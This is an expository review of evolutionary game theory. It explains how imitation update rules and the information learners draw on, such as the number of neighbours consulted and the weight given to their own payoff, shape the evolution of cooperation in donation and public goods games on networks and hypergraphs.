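# Diversity of information in strategy updating and the evolution of cooperation in structured populations

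## Games, networks and rules of imitation

Evolutionary game theory is the mathematical study of how behaviours spread through a population when the success of each behaviour depends on what others do. Its best-known problem is explaining why cooperation is common among people and other animals. A cooperator accepts a loss so that somebody else benefits, while a defector takes such benefits and gives up nothing, so defectors ought to do better and cooperators ought to disappear. One family of explanations is based on the structure of real populations, in which individuals interact with, and learn from, a limited set of neighbours or fellow group members. Cooperators can then end up mostly next to other cooperators, which may be enough for them to survive.

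The same game on the same network can favour cooperation under one update rule and oppose it under another. An update rule specifies how an individual gathers information and picks a new strategy. In most models, the individual looks at the strategies and payoffs of some neighbours (social information), and perhaps at its own (personal information), then either copies one of those neighbours or keeps its current strategy. Recent work tries to trace the differences in outcome to the information that a learner uses: how many neighbours it consults, how much its own experience counts, and whether the neighbours come from one group or several.

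### Two games

The donation game involves two players at a time. A cooperator pays a cost c and the other player receives a benefit b, which is larger than c. A defector pays nothing and gives nothing. With b = 4 and c = 1, the player named in the row receives:

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | b − c = 3 | −c = −1 |
| Defect | b = 4 | 0 |

A player gets 1 more by defecting than by cooperating, whatever the other player does, because defecting avoids the cost of cooperating and doesn't change what the other player gives. If both players defect for this reason, each gets 0 instead of the 3 they would have got by both cooperating.

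The linear public goods game extends the same conflict to groups of m players. Each cooperator puts c into a common pot, which is multiplied by r and shared equally among all m members, including those who put in nothing. *A unified framework for imitation dynamics on higher-order networks* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the payoffs for a player who faces j cooperators among the other m − 1 members: a cooperator gets (j + 1)rc/m − c and a defector gets jrc/m. In a group of four with r = 2 and c = 1, if everyone contributes, the pot grows from 4 to 8 and each member gains 1. If one member contributes nothing, the pot grows from 3 to 6 and each share is 1.5, so the free rider gains 1.5 and each contributor gains 0.5. A contributor gets back only r/m of each unit contributed, here half a unit, and so loses by contributing whenever r is below m. The group gains whenever r is above 1,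 so the dilemma exists when r is between 1 and m.

Each game has a critical value, of b/c or of r, above which cooperation does well. A lower critical value means that cooperation can do well on less generous terms.

### Networks, groups and clusters

In a well-mixed population, each individual is equally likely to meet any other. Defectors then earn more on average than cooperators, and selection drives the cooperators out. A network changes this by limiting who meets whom. Each individual occupies a node and plays the donation game with its neighbours, the individuals it is linked to. On a regular network, every individual has the same number of neighbours, k.

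A link joins only two people, which suits the donation game better than it suits group activities such as a committee or a hunting party. A hypergraph replaces links with hyperedges, which can join any number of individuals, and the members of each hyperedge play one public goods game together. Somebody who belongs to a family, a choir and a work team, each with four members, is on three hyperedges of size four, so k = 3 and m = 4. Here k counts groups instead of neighbours, but the two numbers are equal when every group has two members, because the hypergraph is then an ordinary network. *Imitation dynamics on networks with incomplete information* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) uses an older method that creates group games on an ordinary network. Every individual hosts a game for itself and all its neighbours, so a person with three neighbours plays in four games, one as host and three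 as guest.

Structure helps cooperators by letting them form clusters. Suppose everybody has three neighbours, plays the donation game with each of them with b = 4 and c = 1, and adds up the payoffs. A lone cooperator among defectors earns −3, while each of its neighbours earns 4. A cooperator inside a cluster, whose three neighbours all cooperate, earns 9. At the cluster's edge, a cooperator with two cooperating neighbours and one defecting neighbour earns 8 − 3 = 5, more than the 4 earned by a defector who touches a single cooperator. However, a defector who gets inside the cluster earns 12. Whether the cluster grows or shrinks depends on how its members and their neighbours respond to these payoffs, which the update rule specifies.

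### Four rules for one learner

A defector at the edge of such a cluster has a payoff of 4 and can now revise its strategy. Its three neighbours are X, a cooperator with payoff 5; Y, a defector with payoff 4; and Z, a defector with payoff 0. The learner becomes a cooperator only if it copies X.

Under the rule "copy the best", the learner copies the neighbour with the highest payoff if that payoff exceeds its own. If the best neighbour, X, has 5 and the learner has 4, the learner is certain to switch, and it would be equally certain to switch if the lead were 0.01 or 10. Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2009), in *Evolutionary game theory*, call this rule unconditional imitation and stress that it is deterministic.

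The three other rules involve chance. They first convert payoff into fitness, which is an individual's weight in the competition to be copied. A common choice is F = exp(δ × payoff), where δ is the intensity of selection. At δ = 0 everyone has fitness 1 whatever their payoff, and payoff affects fitness more strongly as δ grows.

In pairwise comparison, the learner first picks one neighbour at random, here X with probability 1/3. If it picks X, it copies X with probability F(X)/(F(X) + F(own)). With exponential fitness this equals 1/(1 + exp(−δ × payoff difference)), the form Ohtsuki and Nowak use in *The Replicator Equation on Graphs*. For δ = 1 and a payoff difference of 1, a learner that has picked X copies it with probability 0.731, so the overall chance of a switch is a third of that.

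Under death-birth updating, the learner gives up its old strategy, looks at all its neighbours, and copies one of them with probability proportional to fitness. The chance of a switch is F(X)/(F(X) + F(Y) + F(Z)), which does not include the learner's own payoff. The name comes from a biological interpretation in which a random individual dies and its neighbours compete to fill the vacancy with their offspring. *Evolutionary dynamics in structured populations* also gives the social learning interpretation, which is the relevant one here.

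Imitation updating, in the narrow technical sense, adds the learner itself to the candidates in the death-birth competition. The learner copies X with probability F(X)/(F(X) + F(Y) + F(Z) + F(own)), so it may keep its present strategy.

| Rule | Payoffs ignored (δ = 0) | δ = 0.01 | δ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the best | – | 1 | 1 |
| Pairwise comparison | 0.1667 | 0.1675 | 0.244 |
| Death-birth | 0.3333 | 0.3400 | 0.727 |
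| Imitation | 0.2500 | 0.2544 | 0.574 |

Each number is the probability that this defector becomes a cooperator. Part of the gap between the rows arises because a learner under pairwise comparison switches less often in both directions, so cooperators also turn into defectors more slowly. The evolution of cooperation depends on the balance between the two kinds of switch across all the places where cooperators and defectors meet, and one learner's probabilities aren't enough to determine that balance.

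The names of the rules also vary between papers. Roca and colleagues use "death-birth" for a rule in which the learner competes with its own neighbours, which is called imitation updating here.

### Two tests of success

When a paper reports that some rule or network promotes cooperation, it may mean either of two quite different things.

One test is the long-run share of cooperators in a simulation. In a typical procedure, Roca and colleagues place 10,000 individuals on a network, make half of them cooperators at random, and run the simulation for 10,000 time steps, with each individual getting on average one chance to update per step. They average the share of cooperators over the last 1,000 steps and over 100 repetitions. The benchmark is the well-mixed population, where the share falls to zero in a prisoner's dilemma (the class of games that includes the donation game). Selection in such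 work is usually strong, meaning that payoffs largely determine who copies whom.

Pairwise comparison can sustain cooperation on a grid. In *Evolutionary prisoner's dilemma game on a square lattice*, Szabó and Tőke had players play with their four nearest neighbours and with themselves. Mutual cooperation paid 1, a defector earned a temptation payoff T from each cooperator, and every other combination paid 0. Players updated by pairwise comparison with a small amount of noise, equivalent to δ = 10, and cooperators survived until T reached about 1.85. With more noise, equivalent to δ = 2, cooperators took over the whole grid when T was below about 1.27 and vanished when it was above about 1.66.

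The other test uses fixation probabilities. In a finite population without mutation, imitation cannot bring back a strategy that has died out, so eventually everybody cooperates or everybody defects. The fixation probability of cooperation is the chance that cooperators take over from a given starting share, often a single individual among N. If payoffs had no influence, a single newcomer at a random position would take over with probability 1/N, since each of the N individuals would be equally likely to have its strategy inherited by all. Selection favours cooperation if a lone cooperator among defectors has a chance of taking over greater than 1/N or, in another version of the test, greater than that of a lone defector among cooperators. Wang and colleagues note that the two versions are equivalent under weak selection for the imitation rules they study. Lin and colleagues generalise the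 second version to any starting share.

Weak selection is the assumption that payoffs only slightly affect who is imitated, so that δ is close to zero. The usual justification is that any one game is a small part of what makes an individual successful. The assumption also makes the mathematics tractable, because one can work out the chance process without payoffs and then add a small correction. Much of the theory relies on it, as *Intriguing effects of selection intensity on the evolution of prosocial behaviors* observes, and papers as recent as *Social comparison shapes the evolution of cooperation in structured populations* (2026) still combine it with death-birth updating.

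Results from the two tests cannot be converted into each other. A share of 60 per cent cooperators describes a long-lasting mixture, while a fixation probability slightly above 1/N describes the direction of bias in a nearly random process that eventually ends. The intensity of selection also changes how the model behaves. Roca and colleagues ran pairwise comparison on lattices and on networks with highly connected hubs, and found that the network's influence shrank as they lowered the intensity in steps from 10 to 0.01. They concluded that the evolutionary outcomes of the strong and weak limits are not comparable. Copy the best has no weak limit, since it depends only on the order of the payoffs. The games often differ too. In Szabó and Tőke's version, a cooperator loses nothing when it meets a defector and earns an extra point from playing with itself, both of which favour cooperators more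 than the donation game does.

### Why the number of neighbours matters

The best-known result of the second kind comes from Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues (2006), in *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs*. For the donation game on a regular network with death-birth updating, selection favours cooperation if

b/c > k.

Selection favours cooperation only if the benefit-to-cost ratio exceeds the number of neighbours, k. The derivation assumes weak selection and a population much larger than k. It also relies on pair approximation, which tracks how often neighbouring pairs share a strategy and estimates all larger patterns from those pairs.

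Imitation copies strategies between neighbours, so neighbours tend to have the same strategy. Ohtsuki and colleagues calculate that, under weak selection, when a cooperator and a defector compete to be copied by the same learner, the cooperator has on average exactly one more cooperating neighbour than the defector, not counting the learner. This extra neighbour gives the cooperator b more in benefits than the defector receives, while helping all k of its own neighbours reduces its payoff by kc. The cooperator therefore has the higher payoff on average if b exceeds kc.

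Putting the donation game's payoffs into their general formula shows the size of the effect. Cooperators who start from a share y take over with a probability of approximately

y + (δN/2) × y(1 − y) × (b − kc).

The first term is pure chance, and the sign of the second depends only on b − kc. With N = 100, k = 3, b = 4, c = 1 and δ = 0.001, a lone cooperator has a 1.05 per cent chance of taking over, against 1 per cent without selection. "Selection favours cooperation" refers to this small increase, and the lone cooperator still dies out about 99 times in 100.

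Ohtsuki and colleagues checked the rule with a million simulation runs per setting, on cycles, lattices and several kinds of random network with 100 or 500 individuals. The simulations agreed well with the rule, though b/c had to be somewhat larger than k, especially in the smaller populations. Exact results for finite regular networks explain much of this difference. Wang and colleagues give the critical ratio as k(N − 2)/(N − 2k), which for ten neighbours is 12.25 with 100 individuals and 10.4 with 500. On networks where individuals differ in their number of neighbours, the average can replace k, but the rule fits less closely.

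The condition depends on the update rule. Under imitation updating, Ohtsuki and colleagues find that b/c must exceed k + 2, so the option of keeping one's own strategy makes cooperation a little harder. Under pairwise comparison, no benefit is large enough to favour cooperation. In their weak-selection analysis, Ohtsuki and Nowak show that this rule behaves like birth-death updating, in which individuals reproduce in proportion to fitness and the offspring replaces a random neighbour, and that defectors always win under both. This result does not depend on pair approximation. For pairwise comparison, Wang and colleagues obtain a critical ratio of 1 − N, a negative number that no act with positive cost and benefit can satisfy. *Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs* gives the same condition for birth-death updating on a broad class of weighted networks. A well-mixed population has this condition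 too, so the network does not change it under these rules.

Populations can also use death-birth updating in some steps and birth-death in the rest. Brewster, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Mixed updating in structured populations*, recount Zukewich and colleagues' result that the critical ratio is then the number of neighbours, k, divided by the share of death-birth steps. With three neighbours, the ratio is 3 if every step is death-birth, 6 if half are and 30 if a tenth are, and it grows without limit as the share goes to zero.

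The same people, playing the same game on the same network, sustain cooperation under one imitation rule and lose it under another. Wang and colleagues suggest looking at what the learner knows. A death-birth learner uses the strategies and payoffs of all its neighbours and disregards its own, while a learner under pairwise comparison gives equal weight to its own and one neighbour's. This difference in information might explain the difference in cooperation, but the rules differ in both the number of neighbours consulted and the use of personal experience, so comparing them cannot separate the two effects. In populations with groups, a learner who consults three people may also find them all in one group or spread over three, a difference captured by Lin and colleagues' measure of "information diversity".

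## Copying the best neighbour or weighing the whole neighbourhood

A learner who copies its best neighbour has to find out what every neighbour earns, and then ignores all except the top earner. This seems wasteful, because the top earner may owe its payoff to an unusual position, and a learner who took the other neighbours into account might choose better. Two models published in 2012 follow this idea. In one, learners average payoffs across the neighbourhood, and in the other, they count how many neighbours disagree with them. Both models produce large gains in cooperation, but only relative to learners who look at one random neighbour, which is a much weaker baseline than copying the best.

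### What copying the best achieves

The result that made networks a standard explanation of cooperation came from *Evolutionary games and spatial chaos* (1992), in which Nowak and May put players on a square grid and had them all copy their best neighbour at the same moment. Players earned 1 for mutual cooperation and T for defecting against a cooperator, essentially the payoffs that Szabó and Tőke later used. In their review, Roca and colleagues reran the game with eight neighbours per player and found that the grid helped cooperators until T reached about 1.7. That limit fell to about 1.15 when they switched to the replicator rule, under which a learner picks one neighbour at random and copies it only if it earns more, with a probability proportional to the difference.

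Comparing payoffs along a straight front between a block of cooperators and a block of defectors explains most of this difference. On the eight-neighbour grid, each cooperator at the front has five cooperating neighbours, and each defector at the front has three. In the donation game the cooperator earns 5b − 8c and the defector 3b. The defector's only cooperating neighbours are those at the front, so it switches if 5b − 8c > 3b, which means b/c > 4. In Nowak and May's game the cooperator earns 5 and the defector 3T, so cooperators advance when T is below 5/3, close to the 1.7 in the simulations.

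When b/c is below 4, the front stops but doesn't retreat. With b = 3 and c = 1, a cooperator at the front earns 7 and the defectors opposite earn 9. But the cooperator also has three neighbours inside its own block who earn 16 each, so its best neighbour is a cooperator and it keeps cooperating. If it instead consults one random neighbour, it picks a defector from across the front with probability 3/8, and may then switch to defection because the defector earns more.

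The threshold of 4 is half the value given by the rule b/c > k for eight neighbours. A cooperator at a straight front has two more cooperating neighbours than its rival instead of one, so 2b must exceed 8c. However, the threshold of 4 concerns the movement of a front, while the rule b/c > k concerns a small bias in fixation probability.

Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2008), in *Effect of spatial structure on the evolution of cooperation*, tested how far the advantage extends. They put players on grids with four, six or eight neighbours each, and used random networks with the same numbers of neighbours as a control. They fixed the payoffs for mutual cooperation at 1 and mutual defection at 0, then varied T and the payoff of a cooperator who meets a defector, S, to produce 1,681 games. These included prisoner's dilemmas and two milder conflicts: stag hunts, where each player does best by matching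 the other, and snowdrift games, where each does best by doing the opposite. Copying the best was the only rule that substantially helped cooperators in the prisoner's dilemma. Under the replicator rule, grids helped cooperation in stag hunts, harmed it somewhat in snowdrift games and made almost no difference in prisoner's dilemmas.

Two of the unsuccessful rules consult every neighbour, so doing this is not enough to help cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma. Under the "multiple replicator" rule, a learner compares itself with each neighbour in turn, which gives it more chances to switch strategy, but the outcomes hardly differed from those with one random neighbour. The other rule, imitation updating, weakened the network's influence further.

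Roca and colleagues attribute the success of copying the best neighbour to its lack of randomness. Fronts stay straight and advance one row at every step. On the eight-neighbour grid, a two-by-three block of cooperators is enough to start this growth. A large random population almost always contains such a block, so the outcome hardly depends on the initial number of cooperators.

The success also depends on clustering, the probability that two neighbours of the same individual are themselves neighbours. It is 0 on the grid with four neighbours, 0.4 with six and about 0.43 with eight. When individuals copied their best neighbour, the four-neighbour grid gave much the same results as a random network, while the other two grids helped cooperators in prisoner's dilemmas more than any other setting in the study. In a clustered network, a defector who has just copied a cooperator is probably also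 linked to some of that cooperator's cooperating neighbours, who support it as a new cooperator. When Roca and colleagues rewired a small share of the links and left most of the clustering in place, the results barely changed.

### Limits of the result

Hauert concluded in 2002 that the benefit of spatial structure was nearly independent of the update rule. Roca and colleagues reply that his simulations of random rules stopped too early, after 48 steps on a grid of 51 by 51 players, when such populations need well over 1,000 steps to settle. *Promotion of cooperation on networks?* (2009) again found a significant gain in cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma only under copying the best neighbour.

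Huberman and Glance raised a different objection to Nowak and May's work, showing that, for one value of T, cooperation vanished when players revised their strategies one at a time instead of all at once. Roca and colleagues found that the timing made an important difference only in a small region of games, most of them snowdrift games, and that Huberman and Glance's example is in this region.

Lozano, Arenas and Sánchez (2008), in *Mesoscopic Structure Conditions the Emergence of Cooperation on Social Networks*, simulated copying the best on two real social networks. One linked 1,133 people at a Spanish university who had exchanged emails, and the other linked 10,680 users of an encryption program who had vouched for each other's keys. In the email network, the share of cooperators fell from nearly 100 per cent when T was close to 1 to about 15 per cent when it was close to 2. In the encryption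 network, it varied by at most 10 per cent over almost the whole range. Average clustering is nearly the same in the two networks, 0.25 in one and 0.26 in the other, so it can't explain the difference.

Lozano and colleagues point to the communities inside each network. The encryption users form communities with few links between them, and many of these communities have a local hub, a member with far more links than the rest. Payoffs in this model add up over all of a player's links, so a hub easily becomes the neighbour with the highest payoff for everyone around it. When learners copy their best neighbour, many of them therefore copy the same hub, and the community tends to adopt the hub's strategy.

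A fourth result is the hardest to reconcile with the view that the rule works because of better information. Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2009), in *Imperfect Imitation Can Enhance Cooperation*, had players follow the replicator rule in some updates and copy the best in the others. In a prisoner's dilemma with S = −0.7 and T = 1.1, on the eight-neighbour grid, each rule on its own led to full defection, while a wide range of mixtures led to almost full cooperation. Under pure copying of the best, a straight front cannot advance because its cooperators earn 5 + 3S = 2.9 and its defectors earn 3T = 3.3. Players using the replicator rule sometimes switch anyway, which makes the front uneven. Beside a bump, a cooperator can have six cooperating neighbours and earn 6 + 2S = 4.6, while the defector next to it has four and earns 4T = 4.4. Defectors who copy the best then switch to cooperation one after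 another along the front.

A learner following the replicator rule uses less information than one who copies the best neighbour, so mixing the two rules uses less information than always copying the best, yet it does better. Roca and colleagues found the same effect when learners occasionally copied a random neighbour regardless of payoff. The gain comes from disturbing the front, and it depends on the game. In the donation game, the uneven front has the same threshold as the straight one, since 6b − 8c exceeds 4b only when b/c is above 4.

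### Averaging the payoffs of each strategy

In *Beyond pairwise strategy updating in the prisoner's dilemma game* (2012), Wang, Perc and colleagues let learners use every payoff they can see. A learner averages its own payoff with those of the neighbours who share its strategy, and separately averages the payoffs of the neighbours who use the other strategy. It then applies the pairwise comparison formula to the difference between the two averages. Wang, Perc and colleagues write the noise as K = 1/δ, so a small K means strong selection.

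Players on a square grid, each with four neighbours, played a rescaled donation game in which only the ratio c/b matters. For comparison, Wang, Perc and colleagues simulated ordinary pairwise comparison with the same noise. They mention copying the best as the other common rule but did not simulate it.

With little noise (K = 0.1), averaging gave more cooperation than pairwise comparison over the whole range of c/b. With K = 0.83, a value taken from experiments with people, the advantage was largest in harsh conditions. Cooperators under pairwise comparison were already down to 19 per cent and close to extinction at c/b = 0.019, where the benefit is more than 50 times the cost. With averaging, 5 per cent still survived at c/b = 0.221, where the benefit is about four and a half times the cost.

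Cooperators also survived in much smaller clusters under averaging. At K = 0.83, they needed clusters of about 6.6 individuals on average to persist, compared with about 76 under pairwise comparison.

A cluster of five cooperators shows how such small groups can survive. One cooperator sits at the centre with four cooperating neighbours, forming a plus sign surrounded by defectors. With b = 6 and c = 1, the central cooperator earns 20. Each of the four arms has one cooperating neighbour and earns 2. The defectors in the notches of the plus sign touch two arms and earn 12, and those beyond the tips touch one arm and earn 6.

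An arm that compares itself with a single defector sees 6 or 12 against its own 2 and will probably defect. No benefit is large enough to change this, because the arm earns b − 4c and its poorest defecting neighbour earns b. Under averaging, the arm credits cooperation with the mean of 2 and 20, which is 11, and defection with the mean of 12, 12 and 6, which is 10. If there is very little noise, it goes on cooperating. In general the cluster survives if

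(5b − 8c)/2 > 5b/3,

or c/b < 5/24, which means a benefit of at least 4.8 times the cost. Wang, Perc and colleagues identify this as the smallest cluster that can persist in the harshest conditions, and the predicted limit of about 0.21 agrees very well with their simulations at low noise. The centre has no defecting neighbours, so its high payoff is safe, and averaging lets the arms share in it.

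Averaging also changes how noise affects cooperation. Under pairwise comparison, cooperators withstand the highest costs at an intermediate noise level (K of about 0.3). Earlier studies had found that this optimum disappears on networks with overlapping triangles. The four-neighbour grid has no triangles, but the optimum also disappears there under averaging. Wang, Perc and colleagues infer that averaging effectively connects players who have no direct link, because the same learner considers their payoffs together.

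In mild dilemmas, where c/b is very small, averaging often fails to eliminate the last defectors, and pairwise comparison is better at reaching full cooperation. At K = 0.83, both rules gave 52 per cent cooperators at c/b = 0.004. The crossover is therefore at a benefit of roughly 250 times the cost, so this weakness matters little for the dilemmas people usually have in mind.

The structure of the network could matter more. In preliminary tests, averaging helped cooperation on scale-free networks, where a few individuals have very many links, provided each payoff was divided by the player's number of neighbours. Wang, Perc and colleagues warn that the gain may be lost if payoffs are not divided. A highly connected defector can then earn far more than anyone else and could dominate an average much as it dominates a search for the best neighbour.

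### Slowing down when neighbours agree

Szolnoki, Wang and Perc (2012), in *Wisdom of groups promotes cooperation in evolutionary social dilemmas*, used the neighbourhood differently. Their learner still uses pairwise comparison, but multiplies the probability of copying by its "learning activity",

w = (number of neighbours with the other strategy / number of neighbours)^α.

With α = 0 the multiplier is always 1, so the neighbourhood has no effect. As α grows, a learner becomes more reluctant to abandon a strategy that most of its neighbours share. With four neighbours and α = 4, the multiplier is 1/256 if one neighbour dissents, 1/16 if two do, and about 1/3 if three do.

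On a square grid with α = 0, cooperators died out once the temptation T reached 1.0358, in a game with essentially the same payoffs as Nowak and May's. Higher values of α raised this limit, and when α was above 1, defectors died out over a range of T. The effect also appeared on grids with three neighbours, on grids with triangles, and in the public goods game. In that game, when α = 0, cooperators needed a multiplication factor of at least 0.748 times the group size to survive, and this requirement fell as α rose.

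The multiplier keeps fronts smooth. A player on a straight front has one neighbour out of four with the other strategy and hardly ever changes, while a player who sticks out beyond the front has three and changes quickly, so bumps disappear. Szolnoki and colleagues started one simulation from a rough front with T = 1.07. With α = 0 the front became rougher and defectors took over, whereas with α = 4 it straightened and cooperators took over after more than 19,000 steps. From a random start, cooperators first came close to extinction, and only their fairly large clusters with straight edges survived to spread later.

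The slowdown applies equally to both strategies, yet cooperators gain from it. To explain why, Szolnoki and colleagues analyse a small step in an otherwise straight front. The defector in the corner of the step touches two cooperators, and either can convert it fairly easily because half its neighbours are cooperators. The defector can convert one of the two about as easily. The other stands on the straight stretch with only one defecting neighbour, and at α = 4 it is 16 times slower to change. The slowdown therefore impedes one of the defector's two possible conversions, while both cooperators can still readily convert the defector. This calculation leaves out other moves, including the reverse case, where the cooperator at the step has difficulty converting a defector on the straight stretch. It also overestimates the temptation that cooperators can withstand. It is best read as a partial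 explanation, with the simulations as the stronger evidence.

### Wisdom or conformity

Szolnoki and colleagues call their mechanism the "wisdom of groups", after the finding that the average of many people's estimates can be more accurate than an expert's. They assume that each neighbour's strategy represents what that neighbour knows, but the model does not average estimates. The learner knows only its own payoff and one neighbour's, as in pairwise comparison. For the rest of the neighbourhood, it knows only how many individuals use each strategy, which is no direct evidence of which strategy has the higher payoff. Neighbours inside a cluster also tend to agree because they copied one another, so their agreement is a poor substitute for independent judgements.

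Mild conformity is a better description. The learner becomes slower to leave the majority, but it doesn't adopt a strategy just because most others use it. When it does compare payoffs, they still determine how likely it is to copy. The model therefore shows that selective reluctance to change can protect cooperation, not that wider knowledge of payoffs does.

Averaging uses all the neighbours' payoffs but ignores how many neighbours each average covers. Gomez Portillo (2013), in *Towards a model of the human society*, argues that learners should take this number into account, because an average over many neighbours is more reliable than the payoff of one. Under the proposed alternative, a learner considers switching only if the other strategy has the higher average payoff. It then switches with a probability that depends on the difference between the two strategies' summed payoffs, which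 gives the more common strategy extra influence.

The learner from the previous section shows how far these rules can diverge. It is a defector with a payoff of 4, and its neighbours are a cooperator with 5, a defector with 4 and a defector with 0. With the intensity of selection, or its equivalent in each rule, set to 1, its chances of becoming a cooperator are:

| Rule | Chance of switching |
|---|---|
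| Copy the best neighbour | 1 |
| Compare average payoffs | 0.912 |
| Compare with one random neighbour | 0.244 |
| The same, slowed by agreement (α = 1) | 0.081 |
| Compare averages, then sums | 0.047 |
| Compare with one random neighbour, slowed by agreement (α = 4) | 0.003 |

Although both rules use the whole neighbourhood, they have opposite effects on this defector. Averaging makes it more likely to switch, because its unsuccessful defecting neighbour lowers the average payoff for defection to 2.67. Counting makes it less likely to switch, because two of its three neighbours are defectors and counting ignores how badly one of them is doing.

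### The best neighbour against the average

Neither of the 2012 models includes a simulation of copying the best, so neither can show that many neighbours are a better guide than the most successful one. Comparing their results with those of Roca and colleagues doesn't settle the question either, because the grids differed. Copying the best did especially well on grids with six or eight neighbours and plenty of clustering, while Wang, Perc and colleagues used grids with four neighbours and no clustering.

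The plus-shaped cluster allows a small direct comparison of the two rules. Under copying the best, a cooperator in an arm compares the centre, which earns 4b − 4c, with the defectors in the notches, which earn 2b, and keeps cooperating if b/c is above 2. Under averaging, b/c must be above 4.8, because the arm's own low payoff dilutes the centre's high one. Wang, Perc and colleagues left out copying the best, but on the test they used to explain their result, it protects cooperators at a lower b/c than averaging does.

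Although averaging is worse than copying the best at defending this cluster, it is better at enlarging it. A defector just beyond the tip of an arm earns b, while the cooperator at the tip earns b − 4c, so a defector who copies the best never joins the cluster. A defector who averages combines its own payoff with those of three defecting neighbours who earn nothing, which gives defection a mean payoff of only b/4. With very little noise, it switches if b − 4c exceeds b/4, that is, if b/c is above 5.33.

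A single cluster without noise cannot show which rule sustains more cooperation in a whole population, but it suggests why both do better than copying a random neighbour. A cooperator at the edge of a cluster survives when its comparison includes a successful cooperator from the protected interior. Copying the best gives that individual all the weight, averaging gives it some, and a learner that compares itself only with a single defector gives it none. Under the rules that performed poorly for Roca and colleagues, learners also had access to the interior cooperator, but chance determined whether they followed it. In these models, how a learner weighs its neighbours' payoffs therefore matters more than how many neighbours it consults, and a fair test of the number alone would have to keep the weighting fixed.

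## How much information a learner uses

Death-birth updating and pairwise comparison differ in how many neighbours a learner consults and in how much weight the learner gives its own payoff. Wang and colleagues vary these two factors independently. In the donation game, whether the number of neighbours matters depends on the weight. Learners who ignore their own payoff support cooperation equally well whether they consult two neighbours or all of them.

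### Consulting some of the neighbours

Everybody has d neighbours (the k of the rule b/c > k). At each step, a randomly chosen learner sees the strategies and payoffs of s neighbours, drawn at random from the d. It gives a weight θ, between 0 and 1, to its own fitness and divides the remaining 1 − θ equally among the s neighbours. It copies a particular consulted neighbour j with probability

(1 − θ)F(j) / [(1 − θ) × (summed fitness of the s neighbours) + θ × s × F(own)],

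and otherwise keeps its strategy. If θ = 1/(s + 1), the learner's own fitness counts exactly as much as each neighbour's, and the expression reduces to F(j) divided by the summed fitness of the neighbours and the learner. The familiar rules are special cases:

| Rule | Neighbours consulted (s) | Weight on own payoff (θ) |
|---|---|---|
| Death-birth | d | 0 |
| Imitation updating | d | 1/(d + 1) |
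| Pairwise comparison | 1 | 1/2 |
| Copying a random neighbour | 1 | 0 |

In the last case the learner copies whoever it happens to see, so payoffs have no influence and strategies spread by chance alone.

The defector from the earlier examples, with a payoff of 4 and neighbours who earn 5 (the cooperator), 4 and 0, now consults two of the three. Its chance of consulting the cooperator is two in three. With δ = 1, its overall chance of becoming a cooperator is 0.575 if it ignores its own payoff and 0.435 if it weighs all payoffs equally. Both values lie between those for consulting one neighbour and all three.

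### The critical ratio

Wang and colleagues derive the critical benefit-to-cost ratio for weak selection on regular networks. Their formula is easier to read with the abbreviation

g = d(s − 1) / [s(d − 1)],

which is 0 when the learner consults one neighbour and 1 when it consults all of them. With six neighbours, g is 0.6 for s = 2 and 0.8 for s = 3, so most of the increase comes early. Selection favours cooperation if b/c exceeds

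(b/c)* = [2θ(N − 1) + (1 − θ)g(N − 2)] / [(1 − θ)g(N/d − 2) − 2θ],

provided that this number is positive. If it is negative, no benefit is large enough.

When learners ignore their own payoff, θ is 0 and g cancels, leaving d(N − 2)/(N − 2d). This is the exact value for death-birth updating, and it holds for every s above 1. For 100 individuals with six neighbours each, it is 6 × 98/88, or about 6.7.

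With equal weights, g no longer cancels. For s = 2, θ is 1/3 and (1 − θ)g is 0.4. The top of the fraction is then 66 + 39.2 = 105.2 and the bottom is 5.87 − 0.67 = 5.2, which gives a critical ratio of 20.2. The same calculation for the other values of s gives:

| Neighbours consulted, out of 6 | Own payoff ignored | Own payoff weighted equally |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | payoffs have no effect | never favoured |
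| 2 | 6.7 | 20.2 |
| 3 | 6.7 | 13.0 |
| 4 | 6.7 | 10.8 |
| 5 | 6.7 | 9.8 |
| 6 | 6.7 | 9.1 |

Wang and colleagues checked both patterns in simulations with 100 individuals and δ = 0.01, comparing the fixation probability of a lone cooperator with that of a lone defector. They also simulated two kinds of network in which individuals have different numbers of neighbours, averaging six. When learners ignored their own payoff, the critical ratio was again the same for every s above 1. It was about 6.4 on small-world networks, where most links are local and a few are long-range, and about 7.2 on scale-free networks.

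The right-hand column overstates the benefit of consulting more people, because learners who consult more people also give themselves less weight. Under equal weighting, a learner who consults two neighbours gives itself a third of the weight, and one who consults six gives itself a seventh. The formula can separate the two effects. If the weight on oneself stays at a third, going from two neighbours to six lowers the critical ratio from 20.2 to 14.4. If it stays at a seventh, the ratio falls only from 10.8 to 9.1. Reducing the weight from a third to a seventh while still consulting two neighbours lowers the ratio from 20.2 to 10.8, nearly as far as making both changes. For these learners, giving less weight to their own payoff therefore helps cooperation more than consulting more people does.

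Consulting fewer neighbours has the same effect on the critical ratio as giving more weight to oneself. The formula depends on θ and s only through the balance between 2θ and (1 − θ)g, so a learner that consults two neighbours out of six and gives itself a third of the weight has the same critical ratio as one that consults all six and gives itself 45 per cent. But Wang and colleagues show that, in general, no self-weight makes full imitation reproduce all of the behaviour of a learner with partial information, even under weak selection.

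These results may seem to contradict the rule b/c > k, in which a larger number of neighbours makes cooperation harder. In a very large population with equal weighting, the formula becomes

(b/c)* = d + 2(d − 1)/(s − 1).

This number rises when a learner has more neighbours to play with and falls when the learner consults more of them. Under the older rules, both change at once, because learners consult either everyone they play with or just one.

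Consulting two neighbours is not always enough in small or dense populations. With equal weights, selection can favour cooperation only if s exceeds (N − 2)/(N − 2d); otherwise no benefit is large enough. This limit is 1.1 for 100 individuals with six neighbours each, but 2.25 for 20 such individuals, so each would have to consult at least three neighbours.

### Two kinds of competition

Imitation makes strategies compete in two kinds of pair. A learner's own strategy competes with those of the neighbours it consults, and the consulted neighbours compete with one another to be copied. In the first kind of competition the rivals are direct neighbours, which Wang and colleagues call first-order competition. In the second, they are two steps apart with the learner between them, so the competition is second-order. Selection favours cooperation if

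2θ × (u₀ − u₁) + (1 − θ)g × (u₀ − u₂) > 0,

where u₀ is the expected payoff of a cooperator, u₁ that of a random neighbour of the cooperator, and u₂ that of a random neighbour of that neighbour. The 2 appears because a cooperator meets its direct neighbours in both roles, once as the learner defending its strategy and once as the neighbour whom the learner might copy.

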